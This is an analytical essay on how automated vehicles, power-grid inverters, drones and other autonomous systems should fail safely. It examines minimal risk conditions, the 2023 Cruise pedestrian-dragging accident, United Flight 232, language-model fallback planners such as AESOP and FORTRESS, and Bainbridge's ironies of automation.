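The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in an essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Under J3016, a level 3 car drives itself, but a person must take over when it cannot continue. A level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without help. If any stop the car can manage meets that condition, then a car that can only halt in its lane would count as level 4. Yet a car that halts in its lane when the driver doesn't respond has long been the standard example of level 3.

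Smith therefore proposes two definitions. The *attainable* condition is the state the vehicle can reach given all its faults, including those in the driving system. The *expected* condition is the state a working driving system should reach in the same vehicle on the same road. It requires stopping outside any active traffic lane, unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings make this impossible.

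If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, a car that stops in its lane has done what Smith expects. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, it may be unable to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, since a working one would have reached the shoulder. He admits that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator could belong to either.

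The van's stop on the rails does not meet Smith's minimum expectation, because losing track of its position is a fault in the driving system. If its motor had failed instead, the same stop would meet the expectation, although the people on the train would be in the same danger. The expectation is useful for deciding whether the driving system has failed, but a regulator would need another test to decide whether people are safe.

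Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* later applied the idea to robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut. He wrote that a car should arguably count as level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also regretted that "minimal risk condition" may soon become "mitigated risk condition". The 2021 text is still current, although its international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review.

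The new name, "mitigated risk condition", has already reached the United Nations, where a vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft rules, noted that they did not require anyone to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. "Mitigated" describes a stop in a traffic lane more accurately, which answers Koopman's complaint, but it also implies less safety, so Smith's floor becomes more necessary.

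There is still a strong case for stopping when in doubt. A car that has lost its sensors may drive into something it cannot detect, whereas drivers behind it can usually see a stationary car with flashing lights and go round it. Smith doesn't dispute this and would let the car that hit the deer stop where it was, but he would insist on calling the stop a failure. However, a company that is criticised whenever its cars block a lane has a reason to make them move on. Koopman suggests that such pressure may help explain what a Cruise car did in October 2023, after months of complaints about robotaxis obstructing traffic and fire crews. This explanation of the motive is conjecture, but the events are well documented.

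### The Cruise accident

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was driving through an intersection in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The fullest account of the incident comes from an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. This makes the documents' findings against Cruise more convincing.

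| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps into the far crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, and the car has accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
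| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived severe injuries, according to Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

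Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It also calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had commanded braking when she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Koopman adds that there were earlier warnings. The software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path would cross the car's.

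The car's behaviour after its first stop matters more here, because it was then stationary and only had to stay there. Its collision software used laser scanners to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the scanners that tracked objects for this software detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its planned response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software drove the car on to find an acceptable place to stop.

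Exponent says the root cause of the car's movement was that its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Correctly identifying the type of impact would have prevented the dragging. However, the software was designed to treat anything the car hit, other than a vehicle or large object, as a possible person. Exponent concluded that failing to classify the pedestrian consistently therefore made no difference to the car's response. Even if the software had correctly identified whom the car hit, the car would still have pulled over after a supposed side impact without waiting for anyone to check. Cruise's engineers had chosen that response long before the accident.

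Koopman argues that no vehicle should move after such a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, they could have kept it still. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

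A rule to wait would also protect people more widely than correcting this one detection error, because it would help even when the car misjudges where a person is in a way nobody has foreseen. It would have caused little disruption, since Cruise had recorded no earlier pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The remote staff would still have needed to interpret the scene correctly, and the company initially classed the accident as minor.

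The dragging ended partly by luck. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, one wheel turned further than the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did. When the rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

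More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but nobody explained it at those meetings. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had intended to show what happened with a video, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

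### The Blue Cut fire

The Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still. Machines on California's power grid have caused the opposite problem by switching themselves off when the grid depended on them.

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California. Smoke and flames caused short circuits, which the grid's protective equipment cleared normally. At 11.45 a.m. one of these faults lasted about four hundredths of a second, and solar plants across the region stopped delivering 1,178 megawatts. Solar plants use inverters to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that the inverters had stopped in response to the fault, which had not itself cut off any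 plant.

About 700 megawatts of output was lost because inverters measured the frequency incorrectly. The fault distorted the voltage, which led them to measure 57 hertz or below, although the true frequency, normally 60 hertz, never fell below 59.867. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz, which is less than one cycle of the current and too short to measure frequency reliably. Once disconnected, they stayed off for at least five minutes. Roughly another 450 megawatts was lost from inverters that paused because the voltage had dropped below 90 per cent of normal, and about 100 more from inverters that then shut down to protect against excess current.

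When a single inverter switches off, it protects itself and has very little effect on the grid. But supply and demand must match at every moment, and grid operators hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss they expect. They had not expected one short circuit to remove so many plants at once. When they looked for similar events, they found eleven between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire.

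Part of the problem was that many manufacturers misread a NERC standard. A curve in the standard showed the range of frequencies within which a generator had to stay connected. Outside that range, a generator was allowed to disconnect if it needed to protect its equipment, but these manufacturers believed it had to disconnect immediately.

The remedy is ride-through, which means staying connected during a disturbance of limited size and length. NERC recommended that inverters wait before disconnecting for low frequency, so that they ignore a brief distortion, and that those that pause for abnormal voltage start restoring their output within five seconds. It also proposed clarifying that inverters may disconnect outside the frequency curve but need not, and considering a ban on pausing inside the equivalent voltage curve. An alert to the industry followed, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut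 Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*. National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* reports that the federal energy regulator was also requiring ride-through capability from renewable generators.

Similar disturbances continued despite these measures. NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four in 2024, including the loss of 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power in March. Even so, ride-through is a good model for the van. The larger system specifies how severe a disturbance a component must tolerate before it may stop to protect itself, and the component's owner accepts some extra wear or risk in return for using the grid.

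### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Road authorities have been slower to set such terms. On 8 July 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to fix the problem and present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

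The letter calls the problem a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in what a system can do even when nothing has broken. Koopman used the same term for the Cruise accident, in which Exponent found no hardware or software faults. The term also fits a car that stops in front of an ambulance as its designers intended. The letter gives no counts and doesn't separate cars that stopped in the way from cars that drove into the way, so we can't tell from it how much of the trouble comes from stopping. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces work on national performance standards for automated vehicles, which could eventually set a limit like those inverters now have.

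### A test for a safe state

Before calling a stopped or shut-down condition safe, a designer should be able to say who is exposed to harm and for how long, whether those people can predict what the machine will do, and who must end the condition.

Exposure and duration fit into a simple calculation. Let *h* be the chance per minute of serious harm to anyone while the vehicle stays where it is, and *h*′ the chance per minute in a better place. Let *T* be the number of minutes until somebody removes it, and *m* the chance that moving it to the better place causes serious harm. If these chances are small and the possible harms are about equally bad, moving is worthwhile when

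*m* < (*h* − *h*′)*T*.

Suppose *h* is one in 100,000 per minute in a traffic lane, *h*′ is one in a million per minute on the shoulder, and recovery takes 20 minutes. The vehicle should then move if its chance of harming someone on the way is below about one in 5,600. A car with working sensors may well meet that condition on a clear road, which supports Smith's floor. A car that has just hit what may be a person and lost track of her falls far short of it. Waiting one minute for a remote operator to look adds a risk of only about one in 110,000, which supports Koopman's rule. On the railway, the van has a two-in-three chance of meeting a train during a 20-minute wait, so it should creep off the track even if doing so is quite risky.

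The calculation depends on counting everybody. The manufacturer will naturally consider the van's passengers and the nearest pedestrians, but *h* should also include the people on the train, the patient waiting for the ambulance, and anyone underneath the van.

Stopping is safer when it is predictable, because other people adjust to what they expect. Drivers can go round a stopped car with its hazard lights on, but a firefighter cannot safely reach under a car that may move again by itself. Grid operators can hold reserves for a loss they know about. The van on the rails would be far less dangerous if the signaller's screen showed it.

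Somebody also has to end the condition, and the designer can only guess *T* without knowing who will do it. That person has to know about the problem, have the means to solve it and have accepted the job.

| Condition | Who is exposed | For how long | Can they predict it? | Who must end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van in an empty lay-by | Hardly anyone | Hours, with little harm | Yes | The parcel company |
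| Van on the rails | Train passengers, people awaiting an ambulance | Until someone moves it or a train arrives | Only if someone tells the signaller | The company and the railway |
| Aircraft circling | People aboard and below | Until fuel runs low | Yes, once controllers know | The pilots, with the controllers |
| Robot holding a patient with locked joints | The patient | Minutes at most | Yes, if a carer is present | The carer, if there is a manual release |
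| Cruise car after its first stop | The pedestrian underneath | Until rescuers free her | Only if the car cannot move again by itself | The fire crew |
| Disconnected inverters | Everyone who depends on the grid | Five minutes or more | Grid operators could not in 2016 | The inverters' own timers, or the grid operator |

A condition can fail this test and still be the best one available. A car stopped over an injured woman was not safe, but every alternative was worse until help arrived. The test is therefore more useful before a vehicle goes into service, when the designer can still change the route, speed or rescue arrangements, than during an accident.

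Those arrangements cost money, and the people who resolve a failure often don't work for the company that caused it. Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising driverless cars. For the level crossing, the parcel company could pay someone to watch the vans, give that person a direct line to the signaller, and agree with the railway in advance on how to remove a van. If it won't do this, it should send its vans by another road.

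## Should a failing system follow a prepared plan or improvise?

Suppose the parcel company adopts the decision line, so any van that fails beyond it creeps forward until it clears the crossing. One morning a van on the rails can no longer determine its position, just as a lorry pulls out of a yard and stalls in the space beyond the crossing. Creeping forward would leave the van on the track behind the lorry. It could reverse or steer onto the grass beside the road, but nobody at the company has considered either.

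A contingency plan is a response that somebody chose and checked before operation, for a failure they foresaw. Improvised recovery means devising a response during the failure, without a prepared plan that fits. Many responses fall between the two. A system can choose from several prepared responses. It can keep the outline of a plan and fill in a detail on the spot, such as which roof to land on. It can also relax a requirement for a while, as drivers do when they mount the pavement to let an ambulance through. When less of the response has been checked beforehand, the outcome depends more on the judgement of whoever or whatever is in control.

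### Reactive and proactive planning

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, define a contingency as an event that switches a vehicle from one "mode" to another. They call such events "known unknowns" because engineers know what kind of event to expect but not whether or when it will happen. A new mode can change how the vehicle responds to its controls (as when a tyre bursts), which positions are safe (as when a parked lorry may hide a pedestrian), or what the vehicle can observe (as when a receiver fails). Small, continuous errors, such as ordinary sensor noise, do not count as contingencies.

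A reactive planner waits until the vehicle has detected the new mode, then applies the response prepared for it. A proactive planner acts while the mode is still uncertain. In the review's highway example, a car in the next lane may or may not cut in. The reactive planner drives on as normal and makes a cautious stop once it detects the cut-in. The proactive planner computes a tree of possible futures and chooses a course that still allows it to continue or give way. The controls have to be the same on every branch of the tree until the other driver's intention is clear, because the vehicle cannot yet tell which branch it will follow.

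Zheng and colleagues find that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively and uncertainty about other road users proactively. This is usually sensible because a vehicle can often detect a broken sensor quickly but cannot detect what a driver intends. The level crossing is an exception, because losing the satellite position is an internal fault that is best prepared for before the van drives onto the rails. A proactive planner would hold the van at the line until there was room for it on the far side, so that it could always either stop before the crossing or clear it. That would prevent most strandings but add some waiting. It would not have helped with the lorry, which arrived after the van had entered the crossing.

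Lost-link procedures for drones combine reactive planning with planning in advance. If the radio link to the pilot fails for more than a few seconds, a drone typically reacts by holding its position in case the link returns, then climbing to a preset height, flying home and landing. This works only if the pilot has chosen a height above any obstacles and, throughout the flight, has kept enough battery charge for the return. Operators of larger drones also give air traffic controllers the route in advance, so the controllers know where the aircraft will go if the link fails. The procedure can still do harm if something has changed since take-off. For example, if a drone was launched from a boat that has since moved, it may return to open water.

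### The case for prepared plans

The main argument for prepared plans is that engineers can check them in advance. The parcel company can test the creep-forward manoeuvre at a real crossing, measure how long it takes and consult the railway. An improvised response gets a few seconds' checking at most, often by the system that has just failed. But checking covers only the conditions someone anticipated. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while performing a pull-over that the company's engineers had chosen long before the accident.

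Prepared plans are also fast. *Contingency Software in Autonomous Systems* (Lutz and Patterson-Hines, 2006) lists speed as a benefit of automatic contingency handling on spacecraft and drones, along with less need for human intervention on long or low-cost missions. A van at 8 metres per second travels 80 metres while somebody thinks for ten seconds. But a stored plan saves only the time needed to compose a response. The vehicle must still identify its situation before it can apply the right plan, and that may be the slower step.

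Finally, other people can anticipate a prepared plan if they have been told about it. For example, air traffic controllers can keep aircraft away from a drone's return route. A plan that only the manufacturer knows would surprise them as much as an improvised response.

Together, these points strongly support following a prepared plan whenever one fits. They do not establish how often a plan will fit or how a machine can detect whether one does.

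### Why no list of events is complete

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that autonomous systems will always meet events their developers did not predict. People will invent new objects after the system is in service. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and count on people nearby to help. Successful products end up in places their developers never studied. Events also combine in more ways than anyone can test, and attackers look for whatever the developers missed.

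Even 20 possible faults give more than a million combinations, far too many for a company to write a plan for each. The lorry would not have been among the 20 either, because it was not a fault in the van.

The argument is convincing about listing events, but designers may still be able to list every response a system needs. If a drone goes out of control over an empty field, for example, cutting its motors is acceptable whatever the cause. Marron and colleagues themselves recommend general rules of this kind, such as getting away from danger, or slowing down when the system cannot interpret what is happening. Designers would separately define "danger" and "slowing down" for each machine. The paper opens with television footage from Japan in 2011 of motorists turning round as a tsunami wave approaches. They needed no plan for tsunamis, and some had probably not seen the wave, only other drivers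 turning.

General rules have exceptions too. "When you cannot understand what is happening, slow down" is good advice almost everywhere, but it would strand the van on the rails. For such cases, Marron and colleagues suggest giving machines ways to find out more. A factory vehicle could nudge an unknown object to learn whether it is an empty box. They also suggest that a machine should notice when an action has not worked, unlike a fly that keeps trying to escape through a glass window. And it should let others help it even when it does not know that it needs help, if only by carrying a printed sticker that identifies it to passers-by. These ideas came from discussions with professionals and a workshop for students. The paper does not test them, though a sticker costs little enough to adopt without a trial.

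### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart at cruising altitude on the way from Denver to Chicago. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces, even though the systems were backups for one another.

The aircraft went into a descending right turn and did not respond to the controls. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the captain, Alfred Haynes, then reduced the left engine's thrust, and the wings began to level. The throttles were the only controls that still worked. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help and reached the cockpit about 13 minutes after the failure. Haynes asked him to take over the throttles of the two remaining engines. Fitch worked one with each hand and steered by using the difference in thrust.

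The aircraft kept pulling to the right and was difficult to hold at a steady pitch. Controllers had intended it to land on an 8,999-foot runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but it was lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway. Haynes chose to continue because turning left was so hard. The aircraft reached the runway at about 215 knots, descending at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

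The investigators had DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator. The pilots could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that training for such a landing would not have helped a crew to make it safely, and that this crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations. One success cannot show how often a method works, but the simulator trials suggest that this method would usually fail and was worth trying only because the crew had nothing better.

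Expertise and time helped the crew. The three pilots on duty had about 65,000 flying hours between them, and Fitch taught others to fly the DC-10. The aircraft stayed in the air for 44 minutes, so the crew could see what each change of thrust did, correct it, and learn to fly the damaged aircraft by trial and error. They could not have learned this way if their first mistake had been fatal.

Communication was just as important. NASA reports that Fitch credited the survivors' rescue to innovative thinking and teamwork by the crew and the controllers. Haynes emphasised cockpit resource management, which trains crews to share information and decisions. In remarks reproduced in the online article *United Airlines Flight 232*, he said that the captain had been the sole authority until about 1980. The people in his cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them but had never practised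 this landing, so he saw no reason to think he knew more about it than the others. Their training had prepared them to work out together a manoeuvre that nobody could have taught them.

Luck also helped. In *United 232*, Haynes (1991) lists it alongside communications, preparation, execution and cooperation, and the Flight Safety Foundation quotes him as saying that the crew happened to try the right things. AVweb's *Al Haynes* adds the good weather, the terrain and the readiness of Sioux City's emergency services. That readiness came from planning, so a prepared response on the ground saved people after the crew had improvised in the air.

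### Language models that choose from a menu

A conventional landing system can measure whether a roof is flat, but it may have no way to represent that the roof is on fire. Language models have learned a lot of general knowledge about such hazards, so robotics researchers have begun using them to choose fallbacks. But the models take time to answer, and their answers may be wrong.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system designed around this delay. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from the robot's earlier normal operation. In the paper's tests, the detector raised an alarm if the scene was less familiar than 95 per cent of the normal ones. A slower language model then determines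 whether the anomaly is harmless or requires the robot to go to one of several recovery regions that engineers defined in advance, such as a field where a drone can land.

While the language model chooses a recovery region, the robot has to stay able to reach all of them. Suppose the model needs at most *K* time steps to answer. The planner computes a path to each region, with the same controls on every path for the first *K* steps. After that the paths separate, and each reaches its region within *T* steps. In practice the drone slows down and descends while it waits. Sinha and colleagues prove that if such paths exist at the start and the answer arrives within *K* steps, the robot will reach whichever region the model chooses.

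In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen region every time. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15 per cent. These figures measure whether the drone arrived, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

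In the simulation, the researchers assumed an answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average when they queried it from the drone's onboard computer. For their physical flights they used the faster GPT-3.5, which took about 3 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average in the simulated example, covers less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds but 47 metres in 19. Newer models choose better, but the proof holds only if the delay has an upper limit, so a good average is not enough. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if the answer is late, though a prepared default is the obvious choice.

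Christensen, Tufte and colleagues built a similar system for boats, called Semantic Lookout (*Foundation models on the bridge*, 2025). Draft international rules for autonomous ships require a predefined fallback when a ship leaves the conditions it was built for. A person must be able to override the fallback immediately, and it may not change the voyage plan without approval. Semantic Lookout therefore draws short, numbered paths over open water on the camera image. A model that processes both images and text picks one of the paths, or keeps the boat where it is, until an operator takes over.

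The researchers tested it on 40 harbour scenes showing fires, diving flags, people in the water and warning signs. At least eleven people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, a version of GPT-5, picked an acceptable path in 68 per cent of scenes and took about 16 seconds. Always choosing the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50 per cent, and always staying put in 45 per cent. Because there were so few scenes, the model's 95 per cent interval runs from 52 to 80 per cent and overlaps with those of both simple rules. The models were much better at describing a scene than at choosing a path through it. In the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the boat slightly closer to the fire in the first ten seconds, but 3.5 metres further away on average after a minute.

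Five runs on the water, in which people raised the alarm by hand, showed that the whole chain could work, although the model took about 30 seconds. Errors in a third of scenes would be far too many for a system acting alone, but the menu limits the damage here because every path on it stays on open water and moves the boat at only one knot.

### Generating a new fallback

A prepared list of fallback options doesn't help if every option is unsafe, as when all the landing sites are occupied. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that finds new places to go. Engineers still write the general strategies, such as "land on an empty flat roof". During normal flight, one model marks matching roofs in the camera image, and another lists broad dangers to avoid, such as "near human" or "high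 temperature". The system stores these results, so the slow reasoning is finished before anything goes wrong.

After an alarm, FORTRESS compares descriptions of nearby objects with the list of dangers, marks the area around any close match as forbidden, and plans a path to a stored roof. If it finds no safe path, it tries another roof or another strategy. On a small drone's computer, finding roofs took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds. After the alarm, each safety check took about a hundredth of a second and planning took about 1.3 seconds.

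In simulation, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof more than 90 per cent of the time, and it failed only when something unsafe occupied every roof. A version of AESOP's planner flew to roofs with fire engines or parties on them, and a planner that avoided every object often found nowhere to go. In a laboratory, a real drone passed over model buildings with a fire, a construction site and parked cars, and landed on a roof garden.

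Ganai and colleagues prove that a robot using *FORTRESS* will stay out of the forbidden areas if it follows its planned path closely enough, but they do not prove that every danger gets a forbidden area. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the system treats a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. An incomplete list is therefore still a problem, although ten broad dangers cover far more events than ten specific ones. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised a person on a ladder as a hazard, even though it treated a person or a ladder alone as safe, but it missed 18 per cent of unsafe descriptions. The embedding model that had worked best for boats did much worse on this robot's data, so an engineer could not have picked the right one for the robot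 from the earlier tests.

Other systems generate the movements themselves. In *FailSafe* (2025), a model takes control of a robot arm every ten steps, checks for a failure, and outputs corrective movements that the arm can carry out directly if it finds one. Zheng and colleagues find that planners often come with formal guarantees against physical hazards such as collisions, but the evidence that systems can handle situations that are unfamiliar or depend on meaning comes mainly from tests.

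### Relaxing a requirement

Sometimes a failing system needs only a less demanding goal, not a new plan. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) describes an underwater vehicle that lowers its own requirements after a fault and raises them again when conditions improve. Engineers set the ideal and minimum requirements in advance.

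The vehicle normally has to produce more than 100 newtons of thrust, and at least 50 in any case. Suppose that over the next second its damaged engine can produce 110 newtons and then only 80. The margin is the lowest value of thrust minus requirement, which is 80 − 100 = −20, so the vehicle fails the requirement. If the requirement drops to 70, the margin becomes 80 − 70 = 10, and the vehicle meets it. The software searches for the smallest reduction that makes the requirement achievable and for the actions that meet the reduced requirement. In this example, it would lower the requirement to just under 80.

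In 100 random simulated missions with failing thrusters and murky water, the vehicle inspected an average of 86 metres of pipeline, compared with 50 for a system with fixed responses. Its results also varied more between missions. The calculation added about 0.35 seconds to each half-second control cycle, which would be too slow for a car. It found no solution in just under 2 per cent of cases.

Chu and colleagues say that the method does not suit hard safety requirements such as avoiding collisions. The parcel company would therefore have to decide which rules a van may relax before using it. A van could relax its delivery time, its speed or even its duty to stay on the carriageway, but it should never relax the rule against hitting people, however urgently it needs to get off the railway tracks.

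### The van and the lorry

Each policy gives a different result when the lorry blocks the van's exit.

| Policy | What the van does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on losing position | Stays on the rails | A train arrives |
| Creep forward after the decision line | Stops behind the lorry, still on the rails | A train arrives |
| Choose from a menu | A model sees the lorry and picks "reverse" | The answer is wrong or late, or "reverse" is not on the menu |
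| Generate a fallback | Drives onto grass that a model marked earlier as clear | The grass hides a ditch |
| Relax a requirement | Passes the lorry on the pavement at walking pace | A pedestrian steps out of a doorway |

How long the van can safely deliberate depends on when the next train arrives. If one passes every 30 minutes and the van has no information about when the next one is due, the chance that a train arrives during a 19-second wait for a model's answer is about 1 per cent, compared with two in three during a 20-minute wait for rescue.

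If the barriers are already closing and the train is 30 seconds away, the system has about 23 seconds to decide, because reversing ten metres at walking pace takes about 7. GPT-4's answers in the AESOP measurements took 19 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the delays follow a normal distribution, about one answer in seven would come too late. A system with a prepared instruction to reverse whenever the way ahead is blocked and the way behind is clear would decide in a fraction of a second.

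Under every policy, the van should also alert the control room at once, so that somebody there can call the signaller.

### When improvisation is acceptable

Let *P* be the chance that the prepared plan ends in serious harm and *I* the same chance for an improvised response. Let *h* be the chance of serious harm per minute while the system deliberates, and *τ* the number of minutes it takes. Improvising is better if

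*I* + *hτ* < *P*.

For the van behind the lorry, *P* is about 0.67 and *hτ* about 0.01, so even a rather risky improvisation would be worthwhile. On Flight 232, *P* was close to 1. In most failures *P* is small because somebody designed the plan for that situation, so improvising is hard to justify.

The difficulty for a machine is recognising whether the prepared plan fits the failure. Suppose the plan fits 99 failures in 100, and following it leads to harm in 1 per cent of the cases it fits and two thirds of those it doesn't. Improvising leads to harm in 10 per cent of cases, whether or not the plan fits. A van that always follows the plan then causes about 166 harmful outcomes in 10,000 failures. If the van instead improvises whenever it judges that the plan does not fit, the result depends on how often it is wrong. The total rises to 204 if it recognises 90 per cent of the real misfits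 but also rejects 10 per cent of the plans that would have fitted. Those are roughly GPT-4's error rates on the AESOP descriptions. If it still recognises 90 per cent of the misfits but wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of the fitting plans, the total falls to 124.

The ability to improvise can make a system less safe even if improvising would help in every case that needs it. The better the prepared plans are, the more often abandoning them will be a mistake. A machine should therefore abandon its plan only if it has strong evidence that the plan has failed, such as a lorry standing in the space the plan requires. Unfamiliar surroundings alone should not be enough.

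Reversibility lowers *I* because the system can correct a bad choice. A robot arm that drops a block can pick it up again. If no train is coming, the van can reverse half a metre, stop and look before it goes further. But it cannot undo crushing somebody, so it must not rely on trial and error where a person may be underneath or behind it.

Other people's reactions also affect *I*. A driver waiting behind the van expects it to go forward and may have pulled up close to its bumper. Reversing lights, a warning sound and a slow start give people time to respond. If nobody can see or hear the warning, the van should plan for people to behave as though it were following its usual rule.

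An improvised action also needs somebody's authority, and this matters equally when a software agent works around an obstacle. Haynes, as commander of his aircraft, had the authority to hand the throttles to a passenger, but the parcel company cannot authorise its van to drive along railway land. The draft shipping rules make a useful distinction by letting the machine choose a short manoeuvre but requiring a person to make any change to the voyage.

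Verified limits make all these conditions easier to meet. A simple mechanism can hold the van to walking pace and stop it if a bumper sensor touches anything, while a model chooses the direction. Engineers then have to check only the limits, much as in the Simplex architecture. Flight 232 had no such limits left, which was acceptable only because every alternative was a crash, and the van is seldom in that position. After the incident with the lorry, the company could test reversing off the crossing, agree it with the railway and add it to the menu, so that the next van would not have to improvise.

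## Can people serve as the fallback?

When a van is stuck on the rails, the parcel company relies on a dispatcher to call the signaller. The dispatcher has to notice that the van has stopped, understand that it is on a crossing, decide to call the railway, and get through in time. If these steps take *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and *t*₄, and the time left is *T*, the dispatcher can help only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ ≤ *T*.

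Suppose a train is six minutes away and the signaller needs two minutes' warning to stop it, so *T* is four minutes. A dispatcher who hears an alarm might notice it in 10 seconds, find the van on a map in 20, decide what to do in 10 and reach the signaller in 60, which is 100 seconds in all. If the screen instead shows "paused" and the dispatcher checks paused vans every five minutes, noticing the problem may take all four minutes.

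The crew of Flight 232 had 44 minutes to learn how to fly their damaged aircraft, and the failure was hard to miss. Many automated systems give a person a few seconds to respond and also rely on that person to notice the problem.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge explained why people often do this job badly. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic controls and take over when these fail.

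Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a beginner again. The task is also harder than normal, because something unusual has usually caused the controls to fail.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine starts without that knowledge.

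People also have difficulty noticing the failure. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect the failure instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

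Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which can conflict with graceful degradation. A van that slows slightly to allow for a weak sensor keeps delivering parcels, but the dispatcher has no reason to check it.

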